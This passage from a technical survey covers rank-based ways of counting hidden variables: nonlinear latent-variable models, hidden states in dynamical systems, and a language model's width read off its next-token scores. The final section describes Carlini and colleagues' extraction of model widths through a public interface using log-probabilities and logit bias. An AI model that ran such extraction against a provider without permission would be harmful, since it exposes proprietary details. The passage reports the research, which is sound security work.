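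| Cubic term | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 4.78 |
| Between latents, coefficient 0.05 | 4.29 | 4.52 |
| From latents to outputs, coefficient 0.01 | 3.42 | 2.21 |
| From latents to outputs, coefficient 0.05 | 2.65 | 0.72 |

Nonlinearity between latents made little difference, as the theorem predicts. Even a small cubic term in the links to the outputs made the results much worse, and more data made them worse still. With larger samples, the statistical test can detect that the tetrads are not quite zero, so the algorithm discards the variables. As a result, a clustering algorithm reports fewer latents, although nonlinearity raises the rank of a block.

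Feedback near the outputs can also raise the rank. *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (Wang, 2023) extends the theorem to loops between the separating set and the outputs, for models in which the effects of different parents add up. In one example, a single latent L influences six outputs and each output influences L in return, all linearly. The covariance block between three of the outputs and the other three has rank 2, because L must be in both C_A and C_B. An investigator who suspects such loops can use half the rank r as a lower bound on the number of distinct variables in the two sets, since |C_A| + |C_B| ≥ r and a variable can be in both.

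### The cross-Hessian of the log density

Covariances summarise a distribution with one number per pair of outputs. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, use the whole probability density p(a, b) of the two groups. Their cross-Hessian is the matrix of mixed second derivatives of its logarithm:

H(a, b) = ∂² log p(a, b) / ∂a ∂bᵀ.

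The matrix of mixed second derivatives of log p(a, b) has one row per output in A and one column per output in B, and its entries can change from point to point. If A and B are independent, log p(a, b) is the sum of a function of a and a function of b, so every entry is zero.

Now suppose that d latents Z carry all the dependence between the groups. The conditional score s_A(a, z) is the derivative of log p(a | z) with respect to a, and s_B(b, z) is the equivalent for b. Differentiating log p(a, b) with respect to a gives the average of s_A over the posterior distribution of Z, which is its distribution given the observed outputs. Differentiating this average with respect to b gives

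H(a, b) = Cov( s_A(a, Z), s_B(b, Z) | a, b ).

This step needs smooth, positive densities but no linearity. To get a rank constraint, Li and colleagues assume that the scores are affine in the latents, meaning linear apart from a constant term: s_A(a, z) = u_A(a) + V_A(a)z, and similarly for B. The constants do not affect a covariance, so

H(a, b) = V_A(a) · Cov(Z | a, b) · V_B(b)ᵀ.

The middle matrix is d × d, so the rank of H is at most d. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, the scores are affine and H has the same rank as the covariance block.

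The rank equals d only if the posterior covariance is positive definite and V_A and V_B both have rank d. As in linear models, the rank falls below d if one latent is an exact linear function of another, or if two latents affect all the outputs in B in the same proportions. Li and colleagues do not claim that such failures are rare in nonlinear models, but the rank is still a lower bound on d as long as the affine assumption holds.

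Some strongly nonlinear systems satisfy this assumption. For example, if X = exp(Z + ε), where ε is standard normal noise, the score is (z − log x − 1)/x, which is affine in z. More generally, the assumption holds if each output is a smooth, invertible distortion of an output from a linear model with normal noise. Li and colleagues also give an example with many nonlinear layers, but each layer first undoes the nonlinear function of the layer before it, which ordinary neural networks do not do.

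The assumption that the score is affine in z fails for the most common kind of nonlinear model. If X = f(Z) + ε and the noise ε is normal with variance s², the score is (f(z) − x)/s², which is affine in z only if f is. The method therefore relies on an approximation for such models.

Li and colleagues bound the error of this approximation. Suppose the posterior distribution of Z lies within a ball of radius δ. Let C_A and C_B be bounds on the curvature of the scores inside the ball, and let H_aff be the matrix that the affine formula gives with the slopes at the centre. Then

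‖H − H_aff‖ ≤ ½δ³(‖V_A‖‖C_B‖ + ‖V_B‖‖C_A‖) + ¼δ⁴‖C_A‖‖C_B‖.

The posterior covariance is of order δ², so the error becomes small relative to H_aff as the posterior narrows, and so curvature matters less when the outputs determine the latents almost exactly. The bound does not strictly apply if both the latents and the noise are normal, because the posterior then extends beyond any ball.

### The cross-Hessian with one latent and two functions

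In the example with z and z², suppose all four noise terms are normal with variance s². The scores are (z − x1)/s² and (z² − x2)/s² for the first group, and the same with x3 and x4 for the second. The cross-Hessian is therefore

```
          1    | Var(z)      Cov(z, z²) |
H   =   ---- · |                        |
         s⁴    | Cov(z, z²)  Var(z²)    |
```

where the variances and covariances belong to the posterior distribution of z. Its determinant is zero only if z² is an affine function of z over the whole posterior. That is impossible for a continuous z, so the rank is 2 at every noise level above zero. The exact rank again exceeds the number of latents.

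The singular values are more useful. The second singular value shrinks relative to the first as noise falls, because z² is nearly linear over a narrow range of z. The table shows this ratio, computed by numerical integration, at the point where all four outputs equal zero.

| Noise standard deviation s | Second singular value as a share of the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 4.8% |
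| 0.1 | 0.9% |

For the covariance block, the share is 50 percent at any noise level. Elsewhere, the cross-Hessian does better than in the table. Where the outputs match a latent value z, the share is about s²/(1 + 4z²)³ for small s, or s²/125 at z = 1.

An analyst who looks only at the zero point and ignores singular values below 5 percent of the largest would thus count two latents at s = 0.5 and one at s = 0.25. The same cut-off would hide a real second latent with a weak effect. The numerical rank of the cross-Hessian is a lower bound on the number of latents only if the analyst has reason to believe that the cut-off is above the effect of curvature.

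### Estimating the cross-Hessian

Li and colleagues estimate the density by placing a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each sample and averaging the bumps. They differentiate this estimate to get the cross-Hessian. To choose a threshold for its singular values, they resample the data with replacement many times, recompute the matrix each time, and record its distance from the original estimate. The threshold is the larger of a high quantile of these distances and a fixed fraction of the largest singular value. They repeat the estimate at several points, leave out points where the density is low, and report the most common rank. They do not prove that this threshold gives the right rank, even with unlimited data.

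The number of outputs limits the method. With N samples, m outputs in the two groups together and kernels of width h, the error is at most of order

h² + √(1/(N·h^(m+4))),

apart from a logarithmic factor. The best width makes the two terms equal, which gives an error of order N^(−2/(m+8)). Halving the error then takes 2^((m+8)/2) times as many samples: 64 times as many for four outputs, 512 for ten and 16,384 for twenty. To show that the rank stops at 50, an investigator needs at least 51 outputs in each group. Halving the error for those 102 outputs would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as many samples.

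Reducing the noise improves the affine approximation, but it also makes the density more sharply peaked and so harder to estimate with kernels. If there is no noise and the system has fewer latents than outputs, the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no ordinary density, so the cross-Hessian does not exist.

Li and colleagues avoid large blocks in their experiments. They run Find One Factor Clusters, which needs only four outputs at a time, with the cross-Hessian in place of the covariance block. They treat each resulting cluster as one latent, then use somewhat larger blocks to find the links between latents. Their proof that these links are correct assumes that the clusters are correct.

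The simulations used 4, 6, 8 or 10 latents, with ten random graphs for each number and ten runs per graph. Sample sizes ranged from 200 to 9,000. The latents depended on one another linearly, but each output was a nonlinear function of one latent plus normal noise. There were five settings for the function: sine, hyperbolic sine, hyperbolic tangent, softplus (a smooth ramp), and a random mixture of these four. Averaged over the five settings, the F1 score for links between latents was 0.974, compared with 0.442 for the best competing method.

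| Latents | F1, cross-Hessian | F1, best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.962 | 0.502 |
| 6 | 0.952 | 0.513 |
| 8 | 0.937 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.163 |

These scores measure how well the method recovered links, not whether it found the right number of latents. The score for grouping outputs into clusters comes closer to measuring that number. With four latents, three outputs per latent and 3,000 samples, that score fell from 0.999 at a noise level of 0.15 to 0.939 at 0.5 and 0.714 at 1. Widening the range of latent values also raised the average number of wrong links, from 0.19 in the narrowest range to 2.40 in the widest. Both trends fit the theory, since noise widens the posterior and a wider range exposes more of the curvature.

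The high averages therefore come from systems that suit the method, with few latents, one latent per output, and low noise. They support using it on small groups of outputs with mild curvature, but do not establish a bound for a network with thousands of hidden units.

### The rank of a Jacobian

*Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (Prashant, Ng and colleagues, 2024) uses predictions instead of densities. Let f(x) be the average of the outputs in one group when the outputs in the other group equal x. The Jacobian of f is the matrix of its first derivatives, which shows how each predicted output changes with each observed one. In a linear model with normal noise, f is linear and its Jacobian has the same rank as the covariance block.

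Under their conditions, this rank equals the number of latents in the smallest separating set. The crucial condition is that x affects the posterior distribution of the d separating latents only through d numbers, g(x). The prediction then depends on x only through g(x), so by the chain rule the Jacobian is a product of two matrices with inner dimension d, and its rank is at most d. The functions from latents to outputs may be nonlinear. The theorem also assumes a version of rank faithfulness, at least two pure children for every latent, and the same number of steps from each latent to all its measured descendants.

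The example with z and z² violates the condition on g. With normal noise, the posterior of z given X1 and X2 depends on x1·z + x2·z², so computing it requires both x1 and x2, although there is only one latent. The Jacobian of the predictions for X3 and X4 is 1/s² times the posterior covariance matrix of z and z², given X1 and X2. This matrix has the same form as the cross-Hessian, up to a scale factor, and also has rank 2.

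The example shows that Prashant and colleagues cannot simply drop their condition on g, although they speculate that their differentiability conditions, including this one, may be unnecessary. Replacing z² with z + z² removes the accidental zero correlations, but the rank stays at 2, so unfaithfulness does not explain the failure.

Their algorithm trains a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to generate data like the samples) together with a table of possible links, rather than computing Jacobian ranks. The training penalises links, and unneeded latents can lose all of theirs, so the algorithm also learns the number of latents. On small simulated graphs with hyperbolic tangent or leaky ReLU functions (two straight lines that meet at zero), the F1 score for links was between 0.95 and 0.97. The best rival scored at most 0.79. Each figure comes from only three runs per graph.

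This is the same algorithm that averaged 0.442 as the competing method in Li and colleagues' simulations. The large difference suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on the type of system. On images of handwritten digits, it produced a graph with 62 latents, but there is no known true number for comparison.

### Tensor ranks with continuous outputs

Nonlinear relations are not a problem when the latents are discrete, but the tensor-rank method of Chen and colleagues also required discrete outputs. *Identification of Latent Confounders via Investigating the Tensor Ranks* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to outputs that may be continuous, though the latents must still be discrete. The extended method divides the range of each continuous output into bins, so that the joint probabilities again form a table. Under a completeness condition, which requires the outputs to carry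 enough information about the latent states, some choice of bins preserves the rank that the method needs.

Suppose z takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and an investigator bins the four outputs finely. The table for X1 and X3 has rank 3, one for each state of z. The table for X1 and X2 has rank 2, because z² is the same for −1 and 1. Nonlinearity lowers the rank here instead of raising it. The rank of the exact table is always a lower bound on the number of joint states of the latents that separate the outputs.

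Turning this into a bound on the number of latents requires knowing how many states each latent can have. With at most q states per latent, k latents have at most q^k joint states, so a rank of r implies at least log r / log q latents. If each latent is binary, a rank of 1,000 implies at least ten latents, however nonlinear their effects. The bound is much weaker for the activations of a neural network. A 16-bit activation can take up to 65,536 values, so only a rank above 65,536 would prove that there is more than one activation.

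## Hidden state variables in a dynamical system

The methods so far ignore the order of the samples. In a system that changes over time, a hidden variable that does not affect the current output may affect a later one, so an investigator can learn about it by waiting. Engineers have relied on this since the 1960s in system identification, which builds a model of a system from its inputs and outputs. The hidden components they count are the system's state variables.

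### The Hankel matrix of an impulse response

A linear system with n state variables follows two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k).

Here x(k) is the list of state variables at step k, u is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. Suppose the system starts at rest and receives an input of 1 at step 0 and nothing afterwards. The input sets the state to B, and each later step multiplies the state by A. The outputs are therefore CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, a sequence called the impulse response.

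The Hankel matrix H has CA^(i+j−2)B in row i and column j. Column j shows the effect of an input applied j steps before the first recorded output, and the rows follow that effect forward in time. Splitting the power of A between rows and columns gives

```
      | C   |
H  =  | CA  | · | B  AB  A²B  … |
      | CA² |
      | …   |
```

The first factor is the observability matrix, which has n columns, and the second is the controllability matrix, which has n rows, so the rank of H is at most n. A system is observable if its observability matrix has rank n, which means that the outputs over time determine the starting state. It is controllable if its controllability matrix has rank n, which means that some sequence of inputs can bring it to any state. The lecture notes *State-Space Realization* (2008) prove that H has rank n if the system is both observable and controllable.

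For a two-state example, let the first state variable become the sum of both at each step, and let the second take the first one's old value. The input enters the first variable, and a sensor measures only that variable. The impulse response is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, and so on, and

```
| 1  1  2 |   | 1  0 |
| 1  2  3 | = | 1  1 | · | 1  1  2 |
| 2  3  5 |   | 2  1 |   | 0  1  1 |
```

The third row of H is the sum of the first two, so the rank is 2, and it stays at 2 for a larger Hankel matrix. We can therefore detect a second variable from the output of a single sensor that never measures it.

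No linear system with one state variable could produce this response, because its Hankel matrix would have rank 1 at most. Ho and Kalman proved the converse by showing how to build a system with exactly as many state variables as the rank. The rank is therefore the smallest state dimension that reproduces the behaviour. Their algorithm uses the singular value decomposition of H to split it into two factors whose inner dimension is the rank. The first row of the left factor is C, and the first column of the right factor is B. Moving every entry of H one step forward in time puts an extra A between the two factors, which lets us solve for A. *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) notes that the matrix must cover at least n steps in each direction, and that the algorithm recovers A, B and C only up to an invertible linear change of state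 variables.

The smallest state dimension can be less than the true one. Adding a third variable that never influences the sensor leaves the impulse response unchanged, and so does splitting a variable in two. If two variables each receive the input and halve at every step, and the sensor measures their sum, the response is 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Each row of H is half the row above it, so the rank is 1 even though there are two variables. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, concluded that inputs and outputs determine only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. De Schutter (2000), in *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory*, points out that an input-output description can miss an unstable part, such as a hidden variable that keeps growing without affecting the outputs.

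Investigators also have to estimate the impulse response from noisy data, and the noise usually raises the rank of H. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), recovering the correct factors requires the estimation error to be smaller than the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix. Detecting a state variable therefore requires better data when its effect is weak.

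### The detection matrix

Building a Hankel matrix from an impulse response requires control over the input. Haehne and colleagues instead let a network run freely from many starting states. Their derivation begins near a fixed point, a state that the network stays in unless disturbed. Small deviations x from this point approximately follow the linear equation dx/dt = Ax, so x(t) = e^(At) x(0). Each measured output is a weighted sum of the N components of x(0), with weights that depend on the measurement time but are the same for every run.

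The detection matrix T has one column per run. Each column stacks the n measured outputs at time t₁, then the same outputs at t₂, and so on up to t_k. With M runs,

T = Θ X₀,

where Θ has kn rows and N columns and contains the weights, and X₀ has N rows and M columns and contains the starting deviations. The investigator knows neither factor, but the rank of T cannot exceed N. It normally grows with more runs and more time points until it reaches N. The estimated number of hidden units is the final rank minus n.

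The algorithm works as follows:

1. Record n + 1 runs, one more than the number of measured units.
2. Divide the number of runs by n, round up, and sample every run at that many evenly spaced times.
3. Build T and read its rank with the largest-gap rule, but ignore gaps at multiples of n and at the positions just after them.
4. Repeat the last two steps while leaving out one to four of the measured units, and take the median estimate. This catches networks whose size happens to be a multiple of n.
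5. Add one more run and start again from step 2, until the estimate stops growing.

Haehne and colleagues measured 30 units in a linear network of 100, although about 10 percent was already enough in linear networks. They also tested four kinds of nonlinear behaviour in networks of the same size. In a network of oscillators close to a synchronised state, the nonlinear equations made the gap smaller, but the method again found all 100 units from 30 measured ones. It needed N + 2 runs, one more than in the linear case, because one run served as a reference.

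The next two tests used Rössler oscillators, a standard model that can produce periodic or chaotic motion. These runs had no fixed point nearby, so the team subtracted a reference run from each of the others. The difference between two runs that start close together also follows a linear equation, though its coefficients change over time. With enough measured units, the estimate was again 100 for both periodic and chaotic motion.

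In this test, the method counted only the variables that the team disturbed. Each Rössler oscillator has three state variables, so the network has 300, but the team disturbed only the first variable of each oscillator. The starting differences therefore varied in only 100 directions, so X₀ had rank 100 and the rank of T could not be higher.

The last test was a simulated biochemical network with nonlinear reactions, unequal link strengths and noise. The method could still find the network's exact size with enough runs. Haehne and colleagues expect it to fail if noise dominates the dynamics or if very few units are measurable. When all the measured units belonged to one module of a modular network, the estimate had the right order of magnitude but was not exact.

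### Porfiri's theorem

In *Validity and Limitations of the Detection Matrix to Determine Hidden Units*, Porfiri (2020) proved that counting the units of a linear system has the same requirement as establishing its observability. Haehne and colleagues had considered counting easier because they wanted only the number of units, not their states.

The proof uses the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which implies that every power of an N × N matrix A is a weighted sum of I, A, A², …, A^(N−1). The same is true of e^(At). The measured outputs are therefore

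y(t) = α₀(t) C x(0) + α₁(t) CA x(0) + … + α_(N−1)(t) CA^(N−1) x(0),

where the α's are functions of time that depend only on A, and C selects the measured units. The matrices C, CA, …, CA^(N−1) form the observability matrix O. The detection matrix is then a product of three matrices. The first contains the α's at the sampled times, the second is O, and the third is X₀. Assume that the eigenvalues of A are all different and that the investigator has at least N evenly spaced times and N independent runs. The first and third matrices then leave the rank unchanged, so

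rank(T) = rank(O).

The detection matrix gives the exact size of a linear network only if the network is observable from the measured units. Otherwise it gives the size of the largest observable part, and more runs or longer recordings will not raise the estimate.

Porfiri's smallest example is a path of three nodes, of which only the centre is measured:

```
2 ─── 1 ─── 3
```

Each node moves towards its neighbours at a rate equal to the sum of its differences from them. Solving the equations for the centre gives

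x₁(t) = ⅓(1 + 2e^(−3t)) x₁(0) + ⅓(1 − e^(−3t)) (x₂(0) + x₃(0)).

The starting values of the two hidden nodes enter only through their sum. The observability matrix has equal second and third columns for the same reason:

```
      |  1   0   0 |
O  =  | −2   1   1 |
      |  6  −3  −3 |
```

The outputs have rank 2, so the method reports one hidden node instead of two, even though removing either node would change the centre's motion. The rank counts the independent ways in which components contribute to a behaviour, which can be fewer than the number of components.

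The count would be right if the investigator measured an end node instead. It would also be right if the two links had different nonzero weights, v and w, because the determinant of O would then have size |vw(v − w)|, which is not zero. But a small difference in weights has a small effect. Suppose the weights are 1 and 1.01, the hidden nodes start at 1 and −1, and the centre starts at 0. The centre would never move if the weights were equal, but here it moves by at most about 0.002, and the investigator has to detect that movement to find the second hidden node.

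In *The detection matrix as a model-agnostic tool*, Celli and Porfiri (2022) studied the same problem in simulated chains of masses and springs. A symmetric chain of three masses seems to have only two if the sensor is on the middle one. When the first mass was set in motion, random differences in spring stiffness of about one part in a million were enough to correct the count. When the middle mass was both set in motion and measured, the differences had to be about 1 percent. These simulations had no measurement noise. In a chain of 25 masses with seven measured, the count was exact only if the signal-to-noise ratio was above 120 decibels, meaning noise below about a millionth of the signal's amplitude. More noise lowered the count. Small irregularities make most real systems observable in principle, but the sensors may still be too imprecise to separate nearly identical parts.

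### Stars and random networks

Symmetry can hide far more than one node. In a star network, one central node links to all the others, which are not linked to each other. The unmeasured outer nodes affect the centre only through their sum, so together they add only one to the rank. In a star of 100 nodes, an investigator who measures the centre and nine outer nodes will find a rank of 11 and report one hidden node instead of 90. Porfiri shows that an exact count in a star of N nodes requires measuring at least N − 2 of the outer nodes. Measuring the centre does not reduce this number, even though the centre links to every other node.

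A path with equal link weights is observable from either end, whatever its length. If the number of nodes is a power of two, the path is observable from any node. A ring is never observable from one node, but two adjacent nodes are enough.

Porfiri also calculated the rank of O for random networks of 50, 100 and 150 nodes in which each node's value moves towards those of its neighbours, as in the path. In homogeneous networks, where nodes have similar numbers of links, measuring fewer than 10 percent of the nodes was enough for an exact count. This agrees with the results of Haehne and colleagues, who used such networks. Porfiri grew the heterogeneous networks by adding nodes that were more likely to link to those with many links already, which produced a few hubs. An exact count could then require measuring almost all the nodes. The choice of measured nodes also mattered more, with standard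 deviations of up to 5 percent, compared with almost zero in the homogeneous networks.

The early successes therefore depended partly on the kind of network. Without knowing a system's structure, an investigator cannot tell whether an estimate of 100 is the size of the whole system or only of its observable part. In a linear system without noise, the estimate is still a lower bound on the full size.

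### Nearby runs in a nonlinear system

In a nonlinear system, even the lower bound can fail. Let a single state variable follow dx/dt = −x², and let the reference run start at x = 1. A run that starts at 1 + d then differs from the reference by

d/(1 + t)² − d²·t/(1 + t)³ + …

The terms in d and d² change differently over time, so the detection matrix of several such runs has a rank above 1, as with z and z² in the previous section. Starting the runs close together reduces this problem. When d is around 0.00001, the d² term is roughly 100,000 times smaller than the d term, which leaves a wide gap in the singular values. When d is around 0.01, the d² term is only about 100 times smaller, and an investigator could mistake it for a weak hidden variable.

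The investigator needs runs whose full states are close but sees only the measured part of each state. Brovia, Zino and colleagues (2026), in *Inference of the size of nonlinear network systems from perceptible dynamics*, address this with a bound on the hidden differences. Let δx(t) be the difference between the full states of two runs and let ‖δy‖ be the size of the difference between their measured outputs over the whole recording. For the linearised system,

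‖δx(t)‖ ≤ e^(α(t−t₀)) / √λ_min · ‖δy‖.

Here α limits how fast differences can grow, t₀ is the start of the recording, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the observability Gramian, a matrix that measures how strongly each possible starting difference shows up in the outputs. This eigenvalue is positive only if the linearised system is observable.

The bound can be loose. In the paper's example with two state variables, α is 3 and λ_min is 0.144 for a recording of length 1. The factor in front of ‖δy‖ is then about 53 at the end of the recording, so the bound allows a state difference of about 0.5 for an output difference of 0.01.

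The theorem also does not fully justify inferring that two states are close because their outputs are similar. It applies to the linearised system, which describes two runs accurately only if they are already close. Suppose the measured variable follows dx₁/dt = x₂² and the hidden one follows dx₂/dt = −x₂. With the same initial x₁, starting the hidden variable at 1 or at −1 gives the same outputs. The linearised system around either run is observable, so the theorem's conditions hold, but the runs are too far apart for the linear approximation to be accurate.

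The algorithm groups the runs into clusters with similar outputs. In each cluster it keeps the runs closest to the average and picks the most central one as the reference. It does not use the average as the reference because the average of runs of a nonlinear system is generally not a possible run. It then subtracts the reference from the other runs, builds a detection matrix from the differences and reads the rank at the largest gap. The final estimate is the average over the clusters.

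Brovia and colleagues tested the algorithm on four types of simulated network. The first two are a chain and a cycle, in which the product of each unit's two neighbours drives that unit. The third is a complete hypergraph, in which products of two or three units drive every unit. The fourth is an ordinary network with a quadratic term in each unit. With only one measured unit, the estimates were accurate for networks of fewer than ten units. For larger networks, they remained consistently accurate only for the complete hypergraph, where every unit affects every other directly.

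In networks of 20 units, the team varied the number of measured units and the range of starting states. The table shows roughly what share of the units they had to measure to get an exact count.

| Network | Starting values within 0.00001 of 0.5 | Starting values within 0.01 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain and cycle | 50% | 80% |
| Complete hypergraph and quadratic network | 10% | 15% |

With the wider range, the chain required measuring 16 of its 20 units (80 percent), which left only four to detect. Using four clusters instead of two reduced that share to about 70 percent. In a quadratic network of 100 units with the narrow range, measuring 17 units was enough. That test used 4,000 runs with 110 time points each.

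The team also added measurement noise to the chain with the narrow range, and noise of 1 percent of the average state made the estimates only slightly worse. This is surprising, because 1 percent of the average state of 0.5 is 500 times the largest starting deviation. Noise that large should hide the differences between runs unless they grow a great deal during the recording, and the paper does not explain why the estimates held up. The result is also hard to reconcile with the very low noise that Celli and Porfiri needed, so it is weak evidence that the method would tolerate noisy sensors in general.

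All these results assume observability. Brovia and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for their networks, which are connected and have random coefficients, and in which each unit affects itself. They warn that structured networks without such self-effects may not be observable.

### Restarting a neural network

A recurrent neural network passes its activations from one time step to the next, so it is a dynamical system. In the simplest design, each recurrent neuron's activation is one state variable. The rank of a detection matrix would then estimate the number of recurrent neurons, which few other rank constraints do.

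The investigator would need more runs than there are neurons. The runs would have to start from nearby internal states that differ in every direction of the state space, and then receive the same inputs. The outputs would also have to be precise enough to show small differences between runs. Celli and Porfiri avoid restarting the system by cutting one long recording into segments and treating each as a separate run. But their system receives no input after the start, whereas a recurrent network usually does, so differences between the segments' outputs would reflect differences in input as well as in state.

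Someone with black-box access cannot set the activations, but can make a small change to an earlier input and then continue with the original inputs. To a first approximation, changing one number at one time step moves the state in one direction, so a network with 1,000 recurrent neurons and ten numerical inputs would require changes at 100 or more earlier steps. The measurements form a matrix with past changes as columns and future outputs as rows, much like the Hankel matrix of Ho and Kalman. Its rank counts only the state dimensions that are both controllable and observable near the reference run. A neuron that stays at zero throughout that run, and would stay there after any small change, adds nothing to the count even if it matters for other inputs.

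For language models, the main obstacle is that text does not allow arbitrarily small changes. Replacing one token makes the internal state jump, and the linear approximation may not hold across that jump. Clustering prompts by their outputs, as Brovia and colleagues cluster runs, would find prompts with similar effects, but similar outputs can come from distant states.

The number of runs required is another obstacle. A transformer, the usual design for language models, stores vectors for every token it has read, so its state grows with the text. If a model has 32 layers and stores two vectors of dimension 4,096 per layer for each token, its state after 100 tokens has about 26 million numbers, and a full count would take more than 26 million runs. Someone who could edit the stored vectors could easily create nearby starting states, but could also count the numbers directly.

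Language models also usually sample their tokens at random. *Detecting hidden states in stochastic dynamical systems* (Succar, Boldini and Porfiri, 2024) extends the detection matrix to random systems by replacing outputs with their probabilities. It studies hidden Markov chains, which move at random between N hidden states while the investigator sees only a coarser output. The probabilities of the hidden states at one step are exactly linear in those at the previous step, so the method needs no linear approximation or nearby starting points, but it does need different starting distributions over the hidden states.

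In one example, three balls are divided between two urns, and at every step a randomly chosen ball moves to the other urn. A sensor shows only whether one of the urns is empty. That urn can hold zero to three balls, so the system has four hidden states, and the method found all four from the sensor's two possible readings. The team had to estimate the probabilities by repeating each run, which adds noise to the matrix, so they replaced the largest-gap rule with a statistical test. Across the examples, reliably counting three or four states typically took about 1,000 repetitions for each of 15 starting distributions, or about 15,000 runs in total.

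As with discrete latent variables, this rank is the number of joint states, not the number of components. Counting all the joint states of 20 on/off components would require a detection matrix with a rank above a million.

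## The width of a language model from its next-token scores

Fully counting the components of a language model's state could take millions of runs, but the model's width d, the number of entries in its last hidden vector h, is much easier to measure. These entries are the hidden components counted in this section. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row per token, to get the logits z = Wh. This linear step is part of the model's design, so the factorisation is exact except for rounding error.

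### Logits, log-probabilities and centring

Let Z be a table of logits with one row per token and one column per prompt. Its columns are Wh₁, Wh₂ and so on, so

Z = W · H,

where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. This is the factorisation M = UV from the first section with inner dimension d, so the rank of Z is at most d. The layers that produce H are nonlinear, but the argument uses only the length of each hidden vector. If a model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its logits occupy at most 4,096 of the 100,000 available dimensions.

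Carlini and colleagues argue that the rank is very unlikely to be lower than d. A lower rank would mean that the hidden vector's component along some direction was zero for every prompt, or had no effect on any logit.

Interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead of logits. The log-probability of token i is its logit z_i minus c, where c = log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, c is the same for every token, but it changes from prompt to prompt. Subtracting it can add one dimension to the space that the output vectors span.

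The first example in this report had one hidden variable, with values 2, 1 and 4, and outputs equal to 1, 2 and 3 times that variable. If those outputs are the logits of a model with three tokens, the tables are:

```
    Logits             Log-probabilities             Centred
| 2  1   4 |     | −4.143  −2.408  −8.018 |     | −2  −1  −4 |
| 4  2   8 |     | −2.143  −1.408  −4.018 |     |  0   0   0 |
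| 6  3  12 |     | −0.143  −0.408  −0.018 |     |  2   1   4 |
```

The logits have rank 1. The table of log-probabilities has rank 2, because its second row is the average of the other two, which are not multiples of each other. In general, c acts like one more hidden variable with a weight of −1 in every output, so the rank of the log-probabilities is at most d + 1.

Centring removes the extra dimension by subtracting from each log-probability the average over all tokens for the same prompt. Since c is the same for every token, it drops out, and the centred table again has rank at most d. Finlayson and colleagues apply this step, called the centred log-ratio transform, before computing singular values. Subtracting the average over any fixed set of tokens would also work. Centring also removes any hidden direction that raises all logits equally, but such a direction has no effect on the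 probabilities.

Taking logarithms is essential because the rank of the probabilities themselves can be much higher than the number of hidden variables. In the example, the three probabilities for a hidden value h are proportional to x, x² and x³, where x = e^h. Three such columns with different values of x are always linearly independent, so the table of probabilities has rank 3 although there is only one hidden variable. With a larger vocabulary and more prompts, a single hidden variable could produce a rank in the thousands.

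### The covariance form

The same constraint applies to covariances. Choose two groups of tokens, A and B, and let W_A and W_B be the corresponding rows of W. Across a set of prompts, the covariance block between their logits is

cov(z_A, z_B) = W_A · Cov(h) · W_Bᵀ.

The middle matrix is d × d, so the block has rank at most d. It has rank exactly d if all three factors do, which requires at least d tokens in each group.

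This is the trek-separation constraint from causal discovery. The entries of h are the latent variables, each logit is a weighted sum of them, and no logit influences another. Every trek between the two groups passes through h, so the d entries of h form a separating set. Spirtes's theorem requires linearity only between the separating set and one group of outputs, and W is a linear map from h to the logits. A trek-separation test on logits would therefore find the same number as the rank of Z. If d were 1, the logits would follow Spearman's one-factor model without the noise, and every tetrad difference would be zero. Extra neurons in the earlier layers would not raise this rank, as with the 100 hidden variables behind three.

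Two difficulties from the earlier sections don't arise here. Unlike a test score, a logit has no noise of its own apart from rounding error, so the two groups can overlap or even be the same. Selection also cannot raise the rank, because the formula holds exactly for any set of prompts, as long as Cov(h) is the covariance over those prompts. A narrow set of prompts can still lower the rank, for example if the hidden vectors vary in only 50 directions.

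If the log-probabilities are not centred, the block can have rank d + 1. The number c is a nonlinear function of h that affects both groups of tokens, so it counts as an extra latent, like z² in the example with one latent and two functions.

Anything that stays constant across prompts also has no effect on the covariances, which can lower the count by one. Almost all language models with a published architecture normalise the hidden vector just before the last multiplication, using either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, so they add up to zero and the vector can vary in only d − 1 directions. It then rescales the result and usually adds a fixed vector called a bias. The bias adds the missing direction back to the table of logits, but not to the covariances, because it is constant. RMSNorm skips the subtraction, so it does not remove a direction.

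| Quantity | Highest rank with RMSNorm | Highest rank with LayerNorm and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | d | d |
| Log-probabilities | d + 1 | d + 1 |
| Centred log-probabilities | d | d |
| Covariances of centred log-probabilities | d | d − 1 |

In causal terms, LayerNorm violates rank faithfulness because it imposes, by design, a linear relation on the d variables in the separating set.

Carlini and colleagues confirmed this difference. They subtracted each token's average logit over all prompts and then computed singular values, which is equivalent to finding the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The singular value at position d dropped for GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, or for Gopher-7B, an RMSNorm model that adds fixed biases. When the averages are subtracted, a rank of 2,047 may therefore indicate a width of 2,048.

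### Widths measured in 2024

Carlini and colleagues were the first to measure the width of commercial language models in this way. They began with six open models, for which they could read every logit. Then, with OpenAI's permission, they measured five of its models through its public interface. The measurements needed both the log-probabilities that the interface returned for a few of the most likely tokens and its logit-bias setting, which let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens.

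| Model | Access | True width | Estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | All logits | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | All logits | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | All logits | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | All logits | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
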